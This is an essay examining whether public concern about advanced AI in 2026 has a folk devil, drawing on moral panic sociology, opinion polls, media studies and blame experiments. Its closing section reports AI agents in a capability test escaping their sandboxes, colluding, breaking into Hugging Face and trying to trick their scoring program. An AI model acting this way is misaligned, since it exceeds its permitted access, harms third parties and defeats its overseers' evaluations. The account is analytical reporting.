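# Who plays the folk devil in concern about advanced AI

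## What is a folk devil?

A folk devil is a type of person whom a society treats as the embodiment of some wider trouble. The term comes from sociology, where it is paired with a better-known one, moral panic. A moral panic is a surge of public alarm in which people come to see a person, a group or a condition as a threat to their society's values, and the term usually implies that the alarm is exaggerated. The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out both ideas in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to two teenage styles, the Mods and the Rockers. Most sociologists since then have treated the folk devil as a necessary part of the panic. So anyone who calls the present worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a moral panic implies that it has a folk devil, though it is not obvious who that would be.

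### Clacton, Easter 1964

Clacton is a small resort on the east coast of England where tougher teenagers from London's East End and north-eastern suburbs had long gathered on holidays. Easter 1964 was wet, and Easter Sunday was the coldest for eighty years. Shopkeepers had little trade, the young visitors had little to do, and a rumour spread that café owners and barmen were refusing to serve some of them. A few groups scuffled on the pavements and threw stones at each other. Others roared up and down on motorbikes and scooters. Some broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol in the air. The police, unprepared and understaffed, made 97 arrests. Cohen describes the two days as unpleasant, oppressive and sometimes frightening.

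On the Monday every national newspaper except *The Times* carried a leading report on the story. The *Daily Telegraph* ran "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups" and the *Daily Mirror* "Wild Ones Invade Seaside – 97 Arrests". Cohen checked this coverage against the local press, court reports and the recollections of people who had been there, and found much of it exaggerated. Only 24 of the 97 people arrested faced charges, though 23 of them had previous convictions. Only about a tenth of the offenders were charged with violent offences, and one case concerned an ice-cream worth seven old pence. The local authority put the damage at £513. A few days later an assistant editor at the *Mirror* conceded that the affair had been "a little over-reported".

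Reports of the next bank holidays followed the same pattern. At Whitsun the *Daily Express* described boys smearing the beaches of Margate and Brighton "with blood and violence", but the recorded violence at Margate came to little more than two stabbings and a man dropped onto a flower bed. Brighton's own papers correctly reported that the beaches were deserted, but the cause was bad weather.

Cohen was most interested in how the names changed meaning. At the start of the decade "Modernist" referred to a way of dressing, and few people outside the group had heard of a Rocker. Even at Clacton the main rivalry was between Londoners and locals, and the split into Mods and Rockers hardened afterwards, partly because of the publicity. Cohen breaks the change into three steps. First a word, "Mod", comes to stand for a status, that of delinquent. Then objects such as a haircut or a jacket come to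 stand for the word. Finally the objects call up the status directly, along with the feelings attached to it. By then a fur-collared anorak or a scooter was enough to provoke hostility, and the Vespa and Lambretta scooter clubs issued a statement dissociating themselves from the disturbances. Under a headline about terror at English resorts, a Dublin paper reported a "Mutilated Mod" dead in a park, although the park was in Birmingham and the body had been found the day before the resort trouble began.

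In the introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen insists that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent or importance, either in itself or compared with more serious problems, not that they made it up. Whether the danger from AI is real and whether concern about it has a folk devil are therefore separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other.

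### A type of person

Cohen defines folk devils as "visible reminders of what we should not be". They belong to a gallery of types that a society keeps to show its members which roles to copy and which to avoid. A folk devil is therefore a type rather than an individual, and the type is widely known, so even people who have never met a Mod know what one is like.

The idea grew out of labelling theory, an approach to crime and deviance that was new in the 1960s. In its best-known statement, the American sociologist Howard Becker argued that deviance results from other people making rules, applying them to someone and successfully labelling that person deviant, rather than from a quality of the act itself. Edwin Lemert added that people who are labelled may begin to organise their lives around the deviant role. On this view, why some boys threw stones is less interesting than how a whole country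 came to believe it knew what sort of boy throws them. Cohen said that he did not take this to mean that societies pick innocent people at random.

A second source of the idea is the work of Orrin Klapp, who sorted public figures into heroes, villains and fools. Ordinary villains can have some heroic qualities. Hayle (2013), in *Folk devils without moral panics*, recounts that Klapp reserved the term "pure villain" for one with no redeeming traits that might cause such confusion. Hayle thinks Cohen's folk devil inherited this lack of redeeming traits. Cohen himself was more critical of Klapp, complaining that he catalogued the types without asking how anyone comes to be cast as one. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, likewise describes Cohen's folk devil as a scapegoat whom people blame instead of the wider causes of a problem, and who loses every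 positive characteristic in the process.

Two later versions turn up constantly. Stuart Hall and colleagues, in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a book about the British alarm over street robbery by black youths, called the folk devil the "reverse image" of all that respectable people know. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda (1994) called it the personification of evil. Hayle finds the first hopelessly vague and objects that the second never says what evil is, which seems fair on both counts. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's more useful legacy is a list of five criteria for a moral panic:

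- **Concern:** people worry more than before about the conduct of some group, or about its consequences.
- **Hostility:** they direct anger at an identifiable group that they hold responsible.
- **Consensus:** a substantial part of the society agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- **Disproportionality:** the worry exceeds what the evidence of harm supports.
- **Volatility:** the panic flares up suddenly and can die away as fast.

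Hostility is the criterion that requires someone to blame. People can be concerned about a flood without being angry at anyone. Cohen similarly distinguishes plain hysteria from alarm about deviance. Someone who sees a strange light in the sky can relieve the anxiety by deciding that it is a flying saucer. Alarm about hooligans also requires a belief about who is to blame, and that belief then guides what the police and the courts do.

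In Cohen's 2002 gloss, outrage can extend from the people who embody a problem to the agencies that should have dealt with it, making them folk devils too. This happened to British social workers in the 1980s, when critics attacked them both for failing to rescue abused children and for meddling in families. On Hayle's reading of Goode and Ben-Yehuda, a group becomes a folk devil when it attracts more hostility than others who pose an equal or greater threat, so anger at a dangerous group is not enough on its own.

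### Why some groups and not others

In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) argues that the five criteria omit something essential to Cohen's account, which is that people read the deviance as a symptom. Commentators say "It's not just this" and go on to the state of the family or the nation. Garland also lists conditions that make a panic more likely, including a sensationalist press, a new or newly reported form of deviance, an audience already on edge, and marginal outsider groups suitable for the role of folk devil. Since these conditions are not part of what defines a panic, a panic without a marginal target would be unusual on Garland's account, though not impossible.

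Cohen comes closer to requiring that a folk devil be weak. In 1993 a group of white youths in London murdered Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, and a judicial inquiry later found institutional racism in the police force that had failed to bring the suspects to justice. Public attention was intense, yet no full moral panic followed. One reason, Cohen argues, is that a successful panic needs "a soft target", with little power and preferably no access to public debate over what events mean. The police had the power to deny or play down the charge, and right-wing newspapers helped them. Later writers dispute whether people with wealth or office can still be folk devils.

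Garland also adds a psychological explanation, that a society chooses particular targets because it can easily project its own guilt and ambivalence onto them. Garland connects the intensity of the recurring panic over paedophiles, for example, to unconscious guilt about negligent parenting and mixed feelings about a sexualised culture. The idea is suggestive but hard to test. Garland passes on an objection from the criminologist Paul Rock that studies of moral panic often fail to show that the background anxieties exist, let alone that they, rather than the deviance itself, produced the outcry. Without independent evidence of the guilt, almost any hated group will seem to fit. Projection therefore works better as a hypothesis about why a folk devil arose than as a way of recognising one.

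### Devils without panics

Hayle argues that sociologists have tied folk devils too closely to moral panics, and that a folk devil can exist without a panic even though every panic needs a folk devil. The evidence comes from five articles in the *Toronto Star*, Canada's largest newspaper by circulation, in which someone described a person or group with a word such as "evil" or "devil".

In two articles, a widow used the word "evil" for people like her husband's killer, and a detective applied it conditionally to the man accused of the murder. The *Star* had run eight articles touching on that murder, compared with five on each of four others that Hayle examines, but some of the eight covered several victims, and Hayle sees no sign of disproportionate coverage. Another article attributed to the prime minister, Stephen Harper, a remark that the left-wing New Democratic Party was a kind of proof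 that the devil exists. Hayle found nothing to suggest that any large group shared his alarm. The remaining two articles concerned a pair of notorious killers, some fifteen years after their crimes, and Adolf Hitler, 49 years after the war. Any panic about them would have ended long before.

Hayle picked the articles by hand to illustrate a possibility, and says plainly that they do not measure how common it is. A grieving widow who calls a killer "evil" condemns him, but she does not create a publicly recognized type of wrongdoer, and neither does one politician's jibe. The articles show that people use the language of devilry in calm times, but not that folk devils can exist without a panic, as Hayle wants to show. Cohen offers better evidence that a folk devil can outlast a panic. He wrote that the Mods and Rockers lived on in collective memory as folk devils of the past, and he expected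 the drug-taker and the student radical to remain folk devils more or less permanently.

If that is right, failing to find a folk devil in the argument about AI would count against calling the argument a moral panic of the classic kind, though finding one would not show that the argument is a moral panic.

### A working yardstick

Sociologists have a checklist for panics but none for folk devils. This is Hayle's most practical complaint, and Hayle leaves the solution to later research. In the meantime, five features from the work above can serve as a working test, though not an established one, since none of these writers proposes them as a set.

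1. The target is identifiable. Accusers have a name for it and can recognise it, as they could a Mod.
2. It has no redeeming traits. This is Klapp's pure villain and Hier's stripped scapegoat.
3. Accusers blame its character or intent, and not merely its conduct or its circumstances. Hayle cites the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who found deliberate harm at the centre of what people mean by evil.
4. It stands for wider decline, which is Garland's point about symptoms.
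5. It is socially marginal, with low standing and little power to answer back, whether from poverty, youth, ethnicity or stigma.

The Mods and Rockers, the textbook folk devils, were easy to identify by the anorak and the scooter, but not everyone saw them as lacking redeeming traits. The prosecutor at the first Clacton trial told the court that the defendants had no views on any serious subject, an inflated idea of their own importance and no regard for the law or for other people's safety. A magistrate at Margate called offenders "Sawdust Caesars", and more than 70 per cent of the public statements that followed used the phrase or a variant of it. Ordinary people were milder. Of those Cohen's researchers questioned at Brighton, 47.7 per cent thought the visitors were ordinary kids out for fun. In a second sample, which included teachers, employers and youth workers, over 80 per cent criticised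 the media's coverage of the affair. Cohen warns against generalising from either group. Still, the Mods and Rockers were pure villains mainly in newspapers and courtrooms, and it would be unreasonable to require more unanimous hatred in the case of AI.

The press said the gangs came to the coast to cause trouble, whereas Cohen thought most of them came hoping there would be some trouble to watch. Commentators usually blamed the young even when they cited boredom, the most popular explanation. About 35 per cent of those who mentioned boredom said that society had offered the young too little, while the rest said that the young had failed to use what they had.

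Commentators treated the seaside fights as part of a wider decline, along with pregnant schoolgirls, marches against nuclear weapons, long hair and smashed telephone kiosks. The *Birmingham Post* compared the youths with the enemy of 1940 and said these internal enemies would "bring about disintegration of a nation's character".

Marginality is harder to apply than the other features, because the Clacton defendants were marginal but the public saw them as rich. All 24 were unskilled, 23 had left school at fifteen, and they had on average fifteen shillings each to last the weekend. A boy who told the Margate magistrates that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque had no bank account, but four years later a speaker at a magistrates' conference was still using the story to show that fines had no effect on such people. Cohen thinks the look of affluence, along with the motorbikes and scooters, made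 the Mods and Rockers more alarming than the slum louts whom respectable people already knew how to disown.

So a folk devil's attributed power, the power that accusers believe it has, can be far greater than its actual power, and only actual power bears on whether it is marginal. Unlike marginality, the other features describe how accusers portray the target, and a target might fit that portrayal perfectly and still be rich. Each feature comes in degrees, and the sociology sets no threshold for counting as a folk devil.

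### What "concern about advanced AI" covers

Concern about advanced AI combines several worries, whereas concern about the Mods and Rockers was more or less a single one. Some people fear that AI systems will escape human control, perhaps through misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intended. In its extreme form this is an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Others worry about losing their jobs, or about power becoming concentrated in a few governments or frontier companies, the firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable models. Parents worry about what chatbots do to children. Other people object to a nearby data centre, a very large building full of the computers on which AI runs, and to the electricity and water it uses.

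These worries overlap, and one person can hold all of them, but they may not have the same culprit. A parent alarmed by a chatbot and a villager alarmed by a building site may be angry at different people, and someone who fears extinction may not be angry at anyone.

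## Whom do the press and the public blame when they worry about AI?

On 16 September 2026 the news outlet Politico released a poll in which 63 per cent of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Two days later Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, treated the figure as a sign of a baseless moral panic, with AI as the election year's scapegoat. That conclusion is hasty, because the respondents were judging a risk and their answers don't show whether they were angry with anybody.

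Discussions of AI polls often conflate fear, distrust and hostility. Pollsters usually measure fear as a belief that AI may do serious harm, and only sometimes as a feeling. Distrust is doubt that the people who build or govern AI will act well. Hostility, in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense, requires a group to be angry at, so it is the only one of the three that bears directly on whether AI has a folk devil. People can have all three attitudes, but many distrust a group, such as estate agents, without thinking its members are evil.

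### Fear of what AI may do

The London firm Public First ran the Politico poll online between 13 and 15 September, with 2,064 adults. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17 per cent called that outcome "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. So only 37 of the 63 per cent chose one of the two strongest answers. Landymore's title overstates this, since someone can think a risk moderate without being terrified of it.

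The timing may also have mattered, because a researcher had just quit the frontier AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging American AI companies to slow down together.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, about half of them very concerned and half somewhat concerned. The word "potentially" makes that statement easy to agree with, and fewer people agree when asked whether extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June in which 27 per cent said humanity would probably go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent of the voters named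 AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" is unfair to people who may simply have been more worried about rent, but a panicked public would probably have named AI more often.

General worry about AI has not surged in the past three years either. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, to 52 per cent by the following summer. It then hardly moved, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. Hammer writes of a sea change in less than a year, but bases this on comparing the Politico question about human extinction with a December 2025 question about whether people favoured data centres.

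Some narrower worries have grown. In the Pew surveys, the share of respondents expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about human extinction from AI rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

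Quinnipiac came closer to asking about a culprit in one of its questions. Given a choice, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question did not distinguish between the humans people might have had in mind, such as a fraudster, a foreign army or the head of a technology company.

### Distrust of the people in charge

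In the same Quinnipiac poll, 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29 per cent had "not so much", and only 3 per cent had a lot.

People can distrust AI leaders in this way and still take a fairly charitable view of their honesty. In a Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity believe their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. If 74 per cent of the public distrusts the leaders, then at least a quarter or so must both distrust them and think their warnings sincere. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different polls. People would not give a pure villain that much credit, but they might think it worse to build a product while sincerely believing it may kill everyone than to lie about the danger.

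The 74 per cent also has no comparison figure. Hayle's test is comparative, so even a version based on distrust would require the same question about the heads of banks, oil companies and drug firms. Without that comparison, the 74 per cent may reflect only the usual suspicion of rich executives.

Many Americans also distrust politicians on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted in late September 2026, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) adds that 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. It quotes a science teacher in Utah who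 mentioned the companies but was mainly frustrated with the president, because "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want".

In a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. British social workers were blamed in much the same way in the 1980s. The remedies people favour are also mostly regulatory. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Support for regulation is weak evidence of anger, because people can want an industry inspected without having anything against those who work in it.

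Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) gives a stronger hint of a target. It describes voters who see AI as one more tool of a system already rigged for the elite. Those voters would be treating AI as a symptom, as Garland's account of moral panic requires, but the description is the firm's interpretation. Alongside this description, it reports that 57 per cent of Americans say the world is moving too fast for them to keep up, and that 79 per cent worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of whole industries. Neither figure measures anger at an elite, let alone at the part of it that builds AI.

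### Anger at the technology

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in the summer of 2026. Half said they were worried. The 2026 sample was large, at 5,154 people, but came from an online panel with quotas rather than from random selection. The researchers finished their interviews on 1 August, so the September warnings from AI leaders cannot explain the rise.

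Thirty per cent is a lot of angry people, and an increase of half in under two years is the best sign in these polls that the mood is turning hostile. But these respondents are angry about a technology. Some may be furious with Amodei or with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, some with an employer who makes them use a chatbot, and some with nobody in particular.

Pollsters have also asked whether people like AI, with conflicting results. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026, 26 per cent viewed AI favourably and 46 per cent negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). The survey also asked about public figures and institutions, and AI did worse than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations, according to *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (The Star, 2026). Yet *Most American voters have favorable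 view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that in a July HarrisX survey of 2,011 registered voters, 56 per cent viewed AI favourably and 36 per cent unfavourably.

A gap that wide probably comes more from how the firms asked the question than from a change in opinion between March and July. AI may look worse in a list of politically charged names. The NBC result fits better with the rest of the year's polling. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the Annenberg survey, those who expected negative effects on the country outnumbered those who expected positive ones by 42 to 17.

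Disapproval of AI is often moral as well as practical. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 59.4 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". This is the language of taboo, which would fit a moral panic. But the respondents were condemning a practice rather than a group of people, and more of them expected it to improve the average person's life than to worsen it.

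### Villains in the news

In Cohen's account, newspapers did much to turn the Mods and Rockers into folk devils. Whether the press has done the same with AI and what the public thinks are separate questions. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tried to study both together in the Netherlands in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*.

Researchers gathered 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that eleven Dutch news titles published between January and October 2023. A computer program rated each sentence containing "ChatGPT" as negative, neutral or positive towards it. Over the same months, the researchers surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times, with 1,212 usable respondents in the first round and 750 in the last. Those who had heard of ChatGPT placed their view on a seven-point scale from "ChatGPT will make society worse" to "ChatGPT will make society better". The researchers used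 each person's reading habits to estimate which coverage that person had seen.

The evidence does not fit a panic, which should have produced more coverage, a more negative tone and more negative opinions among readers. Coverage rose at first and then declined, its overall tone did not change, and the proportion of negative sentences fell slightly. Awareness of ChatGPT among the respondents rose from 56 to 88 per cent, but their average rating of its effect on society was 3.58 at the start, 3.32 in the spring and 3.59 by the autumn, slightly on the negative side of the midpoint. Seeing more news about ChatGPT made people more likely to have heard of it, but seeing more negative coverage had no detectable effect on their opinion of it.

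Dubèl and colleagues conclude that there was no sign of a moral panic, and for the Netherlands in 2023 that seems right. They allow that one might come later, for instance once children use chatbots heavily, because earlier panics often concerned the young. But their design could not have found a folk devil, because the program scored attitudes to ChatGPT. A sentence that denounced the head of OpenAI without mentioning ChatGPT would not have shown up in the data.

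The Dutch counts also start after the biggest jump in coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* analysed 5,846 English-language news articles from the twelve months around ChatGPT's launch and found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after it. Coverage also came to centre more on experts and political leaders. This doesn't show that the press blamed them, since an expert in a news story is as likely to be giving the warning as to be its subject.

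Readers who look for an enemy in the coverage of AI disagree about who it is. In 1964 the historian Richard Hofstadter described a "paranoid style" in American politics and called the enemy in it an "amoral superman". CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024) puts AI itself in that role, and argues that journalists write about AI in a paranoid way whatever their outlet's politics, from Fox News to *The New York Times*.

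Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, studied only Fox News's coverage of AI risk since ChatGPT's release. The coverage mainly cast China as the danger, accused "the Left" of ideological overreach, and left individuals to take responsibility for the risk. Hansen calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a new form of anti-communism. On this account, the danger lies less in AI itself than in its control by the wrong people, who do not include the industry as a whole.

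This is the clearest case of hostility to identifiable groups in any of the studies. Fox News names China and the American left, accuses both of bad intentions, and presents the harm as damage to the whole nation. But China is a great power, and the American left has its own politicians, newspapers and television channels to respond through. The coverage therefore looks more like a culture war, in which each group can publicly defend its values, than like a society turning on one weak group. Fox News has also long been hostile to both, and AI may have given it little more than a new accusation to make. Hansen's study is an interpretation of a single outlet's coverage, and Hansen openly wants a different public conversation about AI. A researcher with other sympathies might classify the same broadcasts differently.

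### Looking for folk devils in a comment thread

*The Digital Construction of Artificial Intelligence as a Crime Threat* (2026), a conference paper, tries to count folk devils in the 229 comments under a YouTube video called "Can Artificial Intelligence Commit Crimes?" The researchers dropped 56 comments that were only emojis, feedback on the channel or requests for other videos. They coded the remaining 173 under five headings: threat perception, folk devil, concern, solutions, and subsidence (comments that played the alarm down).

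"Folk devil" was the second most common code, with 45 instances, or about one for every four comments. When commenters held someone responsible for crimes by AI, they most often named programmers, designers, developers, users and technology companies (33 instances). Sixteen comments proposed restricting AI. "Subsidence" was the most common code, with 50 instances, most of them jokes (28) rather than reasoned objections (3).

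These comments are weaker evidence of a folk devil than they first seem. The video's title practically asks viewers to name a culprit, and saying that a programmer is responsible for what a program does is an ordinary claim about cause and liability. It need not imply that programmers are wicked. The commenters also blamed everyone from large corporations to anyone who uses the software, so they had not settled on a type of person, whereas any newspaper reader in 1964 could picture a Mod. A smaller problem is that the paper gives the 30 comments that treat AI as a threat as 29 per cent, although 30 out of 173 is 17 per cent.

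In the comment thread about criminal machines, jokes that played down the alarm were almost as common as comments that treated AI as a threat. *Social media and moral panics* (Walsh, 2020) argues that social media make panics more likely, because platforms promote whatever stirs up anger and ordinary users can now start a panic without newspapers. If so, this thread ought to have been a good place to find one. It is only one thread, though, and the people who comment on a video are not a representative sample of the public.

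### The missing measurement

None of these figures measures how angry people are with particular groups over AI, and the 33 instances in the YouTube study are a poor substitute for a poll that would. A pollster would have to name the groups (AI executives, AI researchers, people who rely on chatbots, people who protest against them) and ask about each one separately, with bankers or oil executives included for comparison. The pollster would also need to ask whether respondents think each group means harm or is merely careless, and whether they see anything good in it. Respondents would then have to say whether the company that built an AI system, the person who used it, or the government that allowed it should answer for the damage it causes.

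The Quinnipiac poll measured trust in AI leaders, while the Rutgers survey measured anger about AI but did not link that anger to any group. The 45 per cent of Americans who have no trust at all in AI leaders may include most of the 30 per cent who are angry about AI, but the overlap can't be checked because different people answered the two surveys.

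## Is the technology itself the folk devil, or does the concern have no villain?

Some of the people who told the Rutgers researchers that they were angry about AI may have been angry at the technology itself, not at anyone behind it. If so, the technology could be the folk devil. Cohen defined a moral panic broadly enough for a "condition" to be the threat, but his folk devils are people held up as examples of what not to become, and a computer program can't serve that purpose. On a strict reading, a technology can be the object of a moral panic, but the folk devil has to be a person or group.

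Later writers are less strict about the folk devil. Frederiksen and Knudsen (2021), in *Modern Folk Devils*, a collection of case studies by anthropologists and others, first describe folk devils as individuals. They then allow that a folk devil can also be a "phenomenon", or something that exists "only as a potential threat", and their examples range from refugees and hipsters to sugary foods. Greco and Brown, in *The Last Moral Panic*, drop the folk devil altogether and define a moral panic as collective behaviour that is meant to correct something and rests on an irrational belief exaggerating a social problem. By that definition, AI could be the subject of a panic without anyone to blame, but the definition loses Cohen's distinction between alarm about wrongdoers and plain hysteria.

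### The sugar devil

The best precedent for demonising a thing is a chapter in the same collection by the Danish anthropologist Susanne Højlund. It begins with a tree in a kindergarten playground that turned "magic" once a year, when the children found it full of pancakes, soda or sweets. A new head decided to cut it down as part of an anti-sugar strategy. According to Højlund, nearly every Danish school, kindergarten and nursery has a policy on sugar, and staff in some kindergartens inspect the lunchboxes and remove anything sweet. A Danish children's song is narrated by the Sugar Devil, who wants to live in the listener's stomach and torment it until it rains sugar. Adults online describe their cravings similarly, as an uninvited creature in the body.

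People blame sugar for many different things. Teachers say it makes children restless, which is a myth according to the medical research Højlund cites. Kindergarten staff say that a sweet lunch makes the other children jealous. Parents hear that "empty calories" spoil the appetite for better food. Højlund leaves open whether sugar is unhealthy and asks how it came to be blamed for so much. Chemists distinguish sucrose, fructose, lactose and several other sugars, which the body handles differently, but the public blames "sugar" as if it were one substance.

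She takes her explanation from the sociologist Alan Beardsworth, who wrote about food scares in 1990. People ask scientists questions that sound factual, such as whether a food is safe, and expect a clear answer because science has prestige. Scientists often cannot give one, or not for decades, and meanwhile the media circulate simplified pieces of the dispute. Whether AI will escape human control is a question of the same kind.

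Sugar is still an odd devil, because Danes eat more than twice as much of it as the average European and many families set Friday evening aside for sweets. Højlund also says that the Sugar Devil is not a person in Cohen's sense, and that the threat in this panic is "the self" rather than "the other". At a food festival, her team asked families to pick five of ten foods for an imaginary picnic. One boy took the white bread, and his mother laid a hand on his arm and explained that their family preferred brown. The disapproval falls on the boy, and perhaps on any mother who would have let him have it. Because a food cannot feel shame, people who demonise it end up judging those who eat it or serve it.

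Media panics are recurring alarms over new media, from the novel to the video game. They also start with a thing rather than a person, and Dubèl and colleagues treated ChatGPT as a possible subject of the next one.

### One name for many things

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, make the fullest case that the target of the AI panic is a thing. They accept that there is a panic, but argue that it differs from older ones because it stigmatises no marginal group of people. Its target, they say, is a "fictional, hyper-capable, anthropomorphic projection of commercial software products".

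Luccioni and LaCroix begin their argument with the word "AI", which can refer to a mathematical method, a particular model, an app, a field of research, the chips and labour behind a chatbot, or a superintelligence that nobody has built. There is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and they doubt that these things share an underlying nature. A small program that looks for breast cancer in scans and a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are both called AI, though their running costs differ immensely. Posters at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use.

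Luccioni and LaCroix then turn to agency. They think that people who curse "AI" as if this jumble were one creature with its own tendencies strengthen the picture that AI companies exploit, whatever the protesters intend. Such talk also makes an autonomous machine the scapegoat for harm, so nobody asks who designed it, sold it or skimped on its security. Malik (2023), in *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines*, had made a similar complaint three years earlier, that an "obsession with fantasy fears" hides mundane problems such as surveillance and disinformation.

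They are right that the word groups different things together. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) criticizes a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus with a headline about American banks "taking hits from AI agents". An agent here is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. The post listed, among other things, a report that banks were seeing more AI agents access accounts, and a series of cyberattacks in Japan. Lawson objects that such a list turns separate events into one story about machines attacking.

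Folk devils have always been projections, including the Mod of the newspapers. The image of the Mod mattered because real boys at Clacton wore a Mod's haircut, so the police could arrest them and magistrates could fine them. No one can be identified as AI by their appearance. Hostility to "AI" therefore either hurts nobody or falls on whoever happens to be associated with it.

The word "fictional" was also hard to defend by late 2026, although it still fits superintelligence. Luccioni and LaCroix are nearly as suspicious of the claim that existing systems act autonomously, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found unknown security flaws and used them to break into another company. Some of Luccioni and LaCroix's evidence about what the technology can do is old. They cite an experiment in which programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, but it tested tools from early 2025. A program can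 do damage that nobody ordered without having a mind or sharing an essence with every other program called AI.

Luccioni and LaCroix assert that talk about AI hides its makers, but they don't measure whether it does. Two of the six alarming headlines they quote as typical name Sam Altman or Anthropic. The YouTube commenters also mostly blamed people and companies. Even Hammer, who calls AI this year's "weaponized bogeyman", brings in its makers by calling it the Frankenstein monster that the industry's titans have unleashed.

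Luccioni and LaCroix want people to learn the names of the different methods and stop calling them all "AI". Other critics of the industry would also dispute this remedy. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) call the debate over what AI is an "ontological decoy". They argue that companies and financiers benefit from the ambiguity, and that critics who try to clear it up put their effort into an unanswerable question while money and power continue to change hands. Like Luccioni and LaCroix, they worry that the makers escape notice, but they want critics to trace where the money goes instead of debating the definition.

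### Blaming the machine in experiments

Psychologists have tested part of this by telling people about a harm and asking who is to blame. Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) used real cases, such as photo software that attached racist labels to pictures. Participants said how much of a mind they thought the system had, and how much they blamed it, its programmer, the company and the government. In some versions, Joo gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who saw more of a mind in the system blamed it more.

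Whether that reduced the blame on the company depended on how Joo asked the question. When participants had to divide a fixed amount of blame, giving more to the AI meant giving less to the company, but when they rated each party separately, the company got as much blame as before. So the scapegoat argument holds when blame is limited, as it may be in a headline that names only one culprit. It is weaker for public opinion, because people can be angry with both the AI and the company.

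Eight earlier studies fit less well with the idea of AI as a folk devil, since a folk devil is supposed to increase outrage. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) described hiring decisions that discriminated by sex. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decision than when a person had, mainly because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the organisation responsible, which supports Luccioni and LaCroix on the makers.

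Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more if the human could in principle have taken over from the machine. This held even in crashes where the driver of a self-driving car had no time to react.

All these experiments used short descriptions of fairly contained harms. None described a case like the one newspapers reported in the summer of 2026, in which hundreds of agents conspired to cheat on a test.

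### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, each in a closed computing environment meant to keep it off the internet and apart from the other agents. Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks. They found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. It concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program.

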